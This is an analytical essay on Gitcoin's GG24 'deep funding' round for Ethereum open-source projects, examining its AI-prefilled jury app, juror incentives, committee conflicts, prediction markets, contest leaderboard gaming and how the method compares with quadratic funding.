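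For dependencies, Verdict drops pairwise comparison. A project's maintainers see a single table of its dependencies with weights that an AI has already filled in, and they correct the ones they disagree with. In the first sessions, maintainers typically changed four to seven entries, where the old approach might have had them scan 70 dependencies. Several said that the AI had identified the three to five most critical dependencies. One maintainer raised the weights of two dependencies because of upcoming changes to Ethereum that the AI had no information about. The table also lets maintainers see all the weights at once, which the trial's jurors could not do. However, GG24 dropped pairwise comparison at the level where Kronovet had found 89% agreement, which is a little awkward for his conclusion.

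### Getting experts to take part

Verdict launched publicly in December 2025, and Buterin shared the announcement. About 50 people logged in and roughly 20 completed the questions. The earlier trial had 45 jurors, but it ran for longer and relied on personal invitations to known community members. Some people gave up on Verdict because of its login, which required an ENS name (a readable name for an Ethereum address) and could take ten seconds. But Niemerg concludes that motivation was the main obstacle, because nearly all the useful data came from people who had been personally asked.

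Most of the answers came after direct messages from Devansh Mehta, who led the programme. The best ones, including almost all of those on dependencies, came from sessions in which Mehta went through the app with a maintainer, in person or on a call. Maintainers needed to talk through what "impact" meant before they could put numbers on it. These sessions don't scale. The person running them could also influence the answers, so a scheme that relies on them should record them or rotate who leads.

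A full set of questions is a lot of work for a volunteer. Each juror makes ten comparisons and three judgments of originality. The organisers expect each to take 2 to 20 minutes, so the full set takes from 26 minutes to more than four hours. Jurors receive only recognition, while Gitcoin set aside $25,000 to run a contest for the people who predict their answers.

Niemerg would require someone from each of the 98 projects to complete the judging questions before that project could receive any money. These people know the software well, and their answers would produce 980 comparisons, nearly five times as many as the organisers had reported.

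But the rule would give every juror a financial interest in the result, and Verdict lets jurors choose three of the repositories they judge, so a maintainer could choose their own. Maintainers who only want the money can finish fastest by accepting every AI suggestion. The rule would also exclude people who write important software but ignore funding programmes, and deep funding is supposed to reach them. One of the properties Gasquez wants from the system is that projects can get funded without taking part.

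Paying jurors avoids the last problem. A hundred jurors at $200 each would cost $20,000, less than 6% of the $350,000. Payment won't make anyone careful, but an organiser can repeat a few questions and stop inviting jurors who answer them inconsistently.

### AI suggestions and the jury's independence

Verdict's suggestions create a subtler problem, because Niemerg based them on weights made by Gasquez, who competes to predict the jury. For each pair of projects, Niemerg gave a language model the answer implied by these "elo weights", named after the chess rating system, and told it to disagree less than 10% of the time. He had first tried simulating the most active jurors, but the simulations tended to pick whichever project came first alphabetically and to answer 5 regardless of the projects.

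The summaries depend on the same weights. To avoid promotional language, Niemerg told the model each project's rank and gave it examples of how to describe projects at different ranks. So even a juror who ignores the suggested answer has read two descriptions written to suit the expected result.

Gasquez entered the 2025 trial contest and writes that he also took part in the prediction market. Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win* reports that he won a related contest to predict the results of Gitcoin's previous round. The GG24 write-up signed David starts from weights that several AI agents had agreed on. Niemerg also competed in the trial contest before he built the jury's app.

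If jurors lean towards the suggestions, their answers move towards Gasquez's weights, and any list that resembles those weights scores better. This concern is an inference from Niemerg's description of the app and the contestants' write-ups, and no critic seems to have objected publicly. Neither man appears to have hidden anything. Niemerg published how the suggestions work and invited other contestants to contribute models, but none had done so when he wrote.

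Entrants in the dependency contest did notice the equivalent effect. One, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, reasoned that most jurors would probably edit only a few of the pre-filled weights, and so treated those weights as the best guide to the jury's answers. In another entrant's model, a dependency's rank in the pre-filled list accounted for 60% of the predictive value.

The organisers released jury weights for three projects, which show how much the maintainers changed the AI's pre-filled weights. The two sets differed by a total of 1.037 out of a possible 6, so the maintainers moved about a sixth of the credit. They seem to have concentrated on the largest entries. For Prysm, a program that helps run the Ethereum network, three dependencies have exactly 20% each and a fourth has 10%, which look like numbers a person typed. This suggests the maintainers used real judgment about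 where most of the money goes and left the AI's smaller figures largely unchanged. The same AI weights also set the opening prices in the dependency market, so where nobody trades and nobody edits, the market price matches the jury's weight only because both are the AI's estimate.

Suggestions also make agreement between jurors a poor test of quality. Suppose jurors copy the suggestion half the time and otherwise judge as they did in the trial, agreeing 63% of the time with each other and with the AI. Agreement between two jurors then rises to

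0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.63 ≈ 72%,

though nobody has learned anything about the projects.

The simplest remedy is to show the suggestion only after the juror has answered, and to record both the first answer and any revision. Organisers could also hide the suggestion from a random half of the jurors and compare the two groups. They should test the summaries in a similar way, by comparing them with versions whose writer doesn't know the project's rank. These precautions matter most when the AIs share a mistake, because the jury's main purpose is to correct such mistakes, and a juror who has just read the mistaken answer is less likely to do so.

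### Who decides which answers count

GG24 lets anyone with an ENS name act as a juror, so somebody has to remove spam and careless answers. The organisers gave this job to a committee of Mehta, Andrew Coathup and Conor Svenson, who read individual comparisons and keep only those with strong written reasons. Two members can vote to add another. The organisers call the arrangement a stopgap, admit that the committee "holds significant power", and have asked for suggestions.

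All three members have ties to projects that stand to receive money. Coathup and Svenson come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose repositories were in the trial, and the round carried the trial's repositories forward without further checks. Mehta helps run the round, and the organisers added deep funding's own repository to the list of recipients. There is no sign that any of them has misused the position. But there are only about 200 comparisons of seed repositories, so rejecting a few could noticeably change a project's share, and a member who reads the reasons can't avoid seeing which project each answer favours.

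Strong reasons are also an imperfect test of good judgment. An expert may know the right answer and write only one line, while a language model can write a persuasive paragraph for either side. The committee could limit its discretion by publishing its criteria before the answers arrive. It could then publish every rejected answer with the reason for rejecting it, and show what the weights would have been without any rejections. Members should also not judge answers about projects they are connected with.

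Gasquez objects to the secrecy of the jury pool and wants jurors to build public reputations. Yeung and colleagues have a reason for hiding jurors' names while the market is open, since traders who know the names can bet on the jurors' biases instead of on the projects. Organisers could satisfy both by publishing the names after trading closes.

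## Dividing the money by contest and by prediction market

Buterin funded the first round of deep funding himself with $250,000, of which $170,000 was for open-source projects, according to Gitcoin's *DeepFunding*. The other $80,000 was for the people who built the models. In a December 2024 forum post, *Deep Funding - a visual guide in 3 easy steps*, the organisers set aside half of this $80,000 for the models that best matched the jury and half for open-source entries that jurors found interesting. They released data on 40,000 dependencies and planned to announce results on 27 February 2025.

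The work took much longer, and the task became much smaller. The organisers opened *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* with $30,000 in prizes, another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design, and a deadline of 30 June 2025. Entrants then still had to weigh dependencies. By the autumn the organisers were asking only for the weights of 45 repositories. The Ethereum Foundation supported this contest with $25,000, according to *Gitcoin OSS Domain*. The organisers received 30 entries.

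Drips, a service that splits donations between software projects, then used the winning list to divide money among the 45 repositories. Its *Ethereum Deep Funding* links to the list in Gasquez's public code, so the winning model was evidently his. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives no total for this payout and describes GG24 as the first round in which deep funding distributes money. It is therefore unclear how much, if any, of Buterin's $170,000 has reached projects.

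In a side trial, 11 models competed to predict how Gitcoin's previous round, GG23, would allocate $1.5 million, Live Bitcoin News reports. The organisers concluded in *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* that every public funding round should include such a contest. The predictions were easier to score than those in deep funding because they could be compared with the round's actual allocations.

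GG24 is the largest test so far. Gitcoin allocated $550,000 to developer tools and infrastructure, $350,000 of it through deep funding and $200,000 through quadratic funding. Quadratic funding tops up donations from a shared pool and favours projects with many small donors over those with a few large ones. Donors chose projects in October 2025, and Gitcoin says the quadratic money was paid out by 13 November. The deep funding organisers planned to finish only when the next round, GG25, ended. The latest available information is from June 2026. The contest over seed repositories closed on 19 June, and an entrant then in third place wrote in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that they were looking forward to the final results. There is no record yet of a payout.

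### Why the organisers added a market

During the 2025 contest, the organisers also ran a prediction market for the same 45 repositories on a site called Seer. They did so partly because a market removes the contest's incentive to enter several models. Someone who bets on both sides of a question gains nothing, since they pay $1 for claims that together return $1.

Another reason was that contest entrants have to weigh every project. Someone who knows cryptography libraries well still has to weigh 40 other projects, and bad guesses about those can ruin the entry, whereas a trader can bet on the libraries alone. Yeung and colleagues also wanted a method that could run repeatedly without new prize money, so that the weights would stay up to date.

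Their most interesting argument is that prices should be less noisy than the jury. A juror may rate a project far too high for reasons traders can't predict, so traders bet on what a typical jury would say, and the price should settle near that answer. If this works, it is better to pay projects according to the price than the jury's own answers.

The market can remove noise from the answers only if it is settled on answers that traders haven't seen. In the trial, more than half of the comparisons that settled the market were also training or public-scoring data in the contest, so traders could see them. A trader who fitted weights to these published answers was partly predicting their noise.

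### How GG24 chose its projects

GG24 used the trial's winning model to help decide which projects could take part. The organisers collected 201 new repositories through an open call and by asking experts what mattered to Ethereum. The model picked the top 80. The organisers then removed 27 of these by hand, because their code hadn't changed in three months or their own descriptions called them apps rather than infrastructure. The remaining 53, the 44 from the trial and deep funding's own repository made up the 98.

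The organisers call this process "primarily algorithmic or model-based" and contrast it with an earlier quadratic round, in which people argued about the exclusion of genuine projects. The new process reduces their discretion, but they still wrote the list of 201 and rejected a third of the model's choices.

The model learned from jurors' views of 45 well-established repositories, and then had to rank 201 others. Its errors were hardest to catch at this stage, because the market and the jury considered only the 98 that were selected and so couldn't restore a project the model had wrongly left out. The organisers mention one likely example, the analytics site Grow the Pie, which keeps its code in three repositories, none of which qualified alone. Asking jurors to compare a few projects on either side of the cut-off would have been an easy check.

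For GG25, the organisers are considering a cap of 128 projects and a bond for new projects that would rise with the number of nominations. A new project might lose its bond if the market valued the project too low. The bond would discourage hopeless applications, but also maintainers with no money to risk, unless someone else were allowed to post it for them.

### The three markets

The first GG24 market sets the weights of the seed repositories. A dollar buys a full set of 98 tokens, one for each repository, and each token eventually pays a share of that dollar equal to the weight the jury gives its repository. When the organisers last reported, Foundry, a developer toolkit, had the highest price at 3.3 cents, and go-ethereum was at 3.1 cents. A trader who expects the jury to give go-ethereum 5% can buy its token for 3.1 cents and collect 5 cents if the forecast is right.

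In the second market, which covers originality, each seed repository has an UP token that pays its originality score and a DOWN token that pays the rest of a dollar. The third market works like the first but divides credit among one repository's dependencies. In the earlier go-ethereum example, the first market sets the repository's $35,000, the second sets the $28,000 it keeps, and the third divides the remaining $7,000 among its dependencies. At go-ethereum's actual price of 3.1 cents, it and its dependencies would share $10,850.

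The jury won't judge every originality score or every set of dependencies. Refunding the bets on the rest would leave traders with little reason to study them, which was the weakness of Buterin's original proposal. Yeung and colleagues solve this by letting a trader who puts in $98 bet on the originality of all 98 projects at once. If the jury then judges 14 of them, the stakes on those 14 grow to $7 each and the others become worthless. All $98 is therefore bet on questions that the jury answers, whereas with refunds only $14 would be. Since traders don't know which 14 the jury will choose, they have reason to study all 98.

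### Can a project buy itself a better score?

Suppose a project buys its own UP token until the price reaches $1, so that it appears to owe its dependencies nothing. The jury later puts its originality at 80%. The tokens the project bought for between 80 cents and $1 pay 80 cents each, so it loses money on them, and traders who bought DOWN for less than 20 cents make a profit. The organisers conclude that manipulation creates a profit for honest traders. In quadratic funding, by contrast, a project that invents donors risks only its reputation.

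This leaves out what the project gains outside the market. If it has $35,000 to share with its dependencies, raising the price from 80 cents to $1 lets it keep an extra $7,000. If it pushes the price up evenly, it loses about 10 cents on each token, so it would have to buy 70,000 tokens, for about $63,000, before the loss cancelled the gain. The pool that took the other side of bets in the trial held about $44,000. In a small market, the project could push the price to $1 for far less and gain much more than it lost.

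So the protection comes from other traders pushing the price back before the market closes, and a project that bids at the last minute gives them no time. Gasquez raises this problem and suspects that a late bid might be worthwhile for a project. The round's rules partly address this. According to Gitcoin, a juror's judgment may replace the market weight if the organisers suspect manipulation or see high volatility. That gives the organisers a good deal of discretion in the very cases people will disagree about. Paying projects by the average price over the last few weeks would make a late bid much less useful and wouldn't require anyone to judge motives.

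### What the traders did

Traders staked over $10,000 in the trial market. The organisers subsidised ten model builders, of whom five made a profit and three a small loss. The organisers call this good news for a scheme that pays people for accuracy, but it is weak evidence, because ten traders are very few and they could study many of the answers in advance. Under the terms described for GG24, subsidised traders keep any profit and, if they lose, return only what is left, so they have little to lose from a risky bet. One GG24 entrant mentions a subsidy of 200 sUSDS, worth roughly $200.

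The money the organisers lost is more informative. They took the other side of the bets through an automated market maker, a pool of tokens that always quotes a price. They put in $44,000 and got back about $38,000. Such a pool generally loses money when traders move its prices towards the eventual result, so the loss of about $6,000 suggests that prices ended up closer to the jury's weights than they started. The organisers treat the loss as the cost of the information. Whether it was worth paying depends on how the final prices compared with the winning contest entry, which cost nothing extra, but the organisers don't report that comparison.

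GG24 had attracted only about $1,500 in trades when the organisers last reported, less than half a percent of the money at stake. The opening prices of the seed repositories came from the trial's winning model. With so little trading, much of the final division may just be that model's output, in which case the market would have added expense but changed little.

The effect of trades also depends on the size of the pool. The organisers say that prices barely move if they put in too much money and swing wildly if they put in too little, so their choice of pool size influences what every project receives. They want to try a market maker whose depth grows as people trade, but don't know of a standard open-source version.

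Gasquez has a different complaint, that arriving early can matter more than having a good model. Suppose a token opens at 1 cent and the jury will eventually value it at 4. A trader with a crude model arrives first and buys until the price is 3 cents. A second trader, whose model is exactly right, buys from 3 to 4. If each cent of movement takes the same number of tokens, the first trader earns eight times as much as the second. Rewarding speed this way might be acceptable in an ordinary market, where it helps prices reflect news quickly, but here nothing is urgent, and the organisers need someone to do the last, difficult part of the work. Running a contest alongside the market helps because it can reward a good model that arrives late.

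### What the contestants found

In the 2025 contest, simple methods competed well with elaborate ones. A team from Bhutan joined about five hours before the deadline and fitted weights directly to the jury's comparisons, using no information about the projects. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes the team's surprise at going straight to the top of the leaderboard, though they knew they had overfitted. Another entrant trained a neural network on the graph of comparisons and reached the provisional top ten, but earned nothing on the final data.

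The Bhutanese team also argued that the organisers had split the jury's answers unevenly between training and testing, and called this a failure of credible neutrality. Their reasoning is sound whatever the size of the imbalance, because if the winning list sets the payments, the choice of answers for the final test helps decide who gets paid. Organisers should publish the rule for the split before any answers arrive.

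The GG24 contest fits a set of weights to the jury's comparisons and scores each list by adding up its absolute differences from those weights. Half the score is the share of the money that the list would send to the wrong projects by the jury's standard. One entrant tested ranking projects by their position in the dependency graph, using PageRank, a web search method that rates a page highly if other highly rated pages link to it. The entrant found a correlation of −0.13 with the jury's weights.

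With at most 98 projects, a correlation of −0.13 is hard to tell from zero, so the entrant goes too far in concluding that centrality measures "the opposite of importance here". Still, the correlation is far below the strong positive one that would make a jury unnecessary. The entrant's explanation is plausible, namely that jurors value the programs that run the network and the specifications they follow, and few other projects import those. The cryptography library blst has 26 dependents among the projects but received only a moderate weight.

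Another entrant, Ash, submitted the market's prices as a list and scored 0.39, which would misplace about 19% of the money. The best model Ash built before the organisers released any jury weights scored 0.25, or about 13%. The comparison favours the model, since Ash had improved it using repeated feedback from the leaderboard, which the market didn't have. Still, it is the thread's only direct check of the GG24 prices, and it gives no reason to prefer the market.

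On 3 June 2026, the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. An entrant called Achankun copied them and gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing. Achankun's score fell from 0.26 to 0.00000000005, which put the entrant first. The third-placed entrant also copied the 50 weights but gave the other 48 repositories sensible ones, and scored almost as close to perfect. Scores on the public leaderboard evidently didn't depend on those 48.

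So neither score shows any ability to predict the jury. Ash estimates that 39 of the 48 deserve about 21% of all the credit. If that is right, Achankun's list has a true error of at least 0.42, about what its author started with three months earlier, and using it to divide the money would leave nearly half the projects with nothing. The organisers can avoid this by ranking entries on fresh answers, as they intend to.

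The dependency contest had the same problem, but worse. Its public score covered only 3 of 83 repositories, and the organisers also released the jury's weights for those three. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, Ash reports a score of 0.08 with prompts written while looking at the correct answers, against 0.36 for a more general model. Ash used those prompts only for the three repositories.

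The write-ups are more useful than the scores for learning about AI judgment. Ash found that language models "understood the story but missed the magnitude". For example, they overrated some programs because of their category, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was badly wrong about Solidity. Results improved when Ash asked for a percentage of the funding instead of a rating out of 100, although Buterin thinks human jurors handle percentages badly. Checking the code also helped. The models had rated a testing library called chai as unimportant to Hardhat, a developer tool, until Ash counted 161 Hardhat files that import it.

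Open entry also brings in worthless work. One polished submission in the GG24 thread presents a "production-grade, mathematically rigorous pipeline", but its comparisons come from a placeholder that scrambles the repositories' names into numbers, so its weights are effectively random. The scoring should filter out such entries, though someone still has to read them because the organisers offer $10,000 for good write-ups.

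### Would something simpler do as well?

Gasquez asks why the organisers don't pay projects directly from the jury's comparisons, if they are already collecting enough of them to connect all the projects. This is a strong objection for the trial's 45 repositories. The jury had made about 700 comparisons, and the Bhutanese team's fit shows that much of the contest consisted of recovering weights from them. The best reply is that prices remove noise, but the trial didn't test this properly.

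The objection is much weaker for dependencies. GG24 has 3,677 repository-dependency pairs, and the jury had made about 240 judgments on them as of the last report. A direct calculation can't cover the remaining pairs, so some other method has to extend the jury's judgments to them. Even among the 98 seed repositories, 39 didn't appear in the comparisons released in June. A reasonable compromise would be to pay directly from the jury's answers where there are plenty and use the submitters' lists elsewhere.

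Deep funding is harder to compare with quadratic funding, because quadratic funding measures what donors like and deep funding predicts what experts would say. Deep funding also costs more in prizes, subsidies and money tied up in the pools. The organisers recommend quadratic funding for discovering new projects and deep funding for dividing money among established ones. They complain that existing methods treat very unequal projects alike, and point out that Grow the Pie once received as much from another funder as Protocol Guild, which represents the developers of Ethereum's core software.

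That may well be a mistake, but nobody has shown that deep funding makes fewer such mistakes. Gasquez notes that image recognition researchers could count how often a program identified an object correctly, and asks what the equivalent would be here. The measures in the organisers' status report are mostly counts of participation, such as the number of jurors, traders and valid entries. The organisers also plan to track how many of the roughly 3,000 funded repositories claim their money. All of these numbers could rise even if the money went to the wrong projects.

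GG24 could allow a better comparison, because the organisers invited applicants from the quadratic round to enter their repositories for deep funding too. For the projects in both, a new panel could compare the two divisions of the money without knowing which method produced each. The organisers could also hold back a few hundred jury answers and use them to score the market's prices, the winning list, a direct fit to the other answers, and an equal split. If the market can't beat the direct fit even where the jury's answers are sparse, there is little reason to pay for a market.
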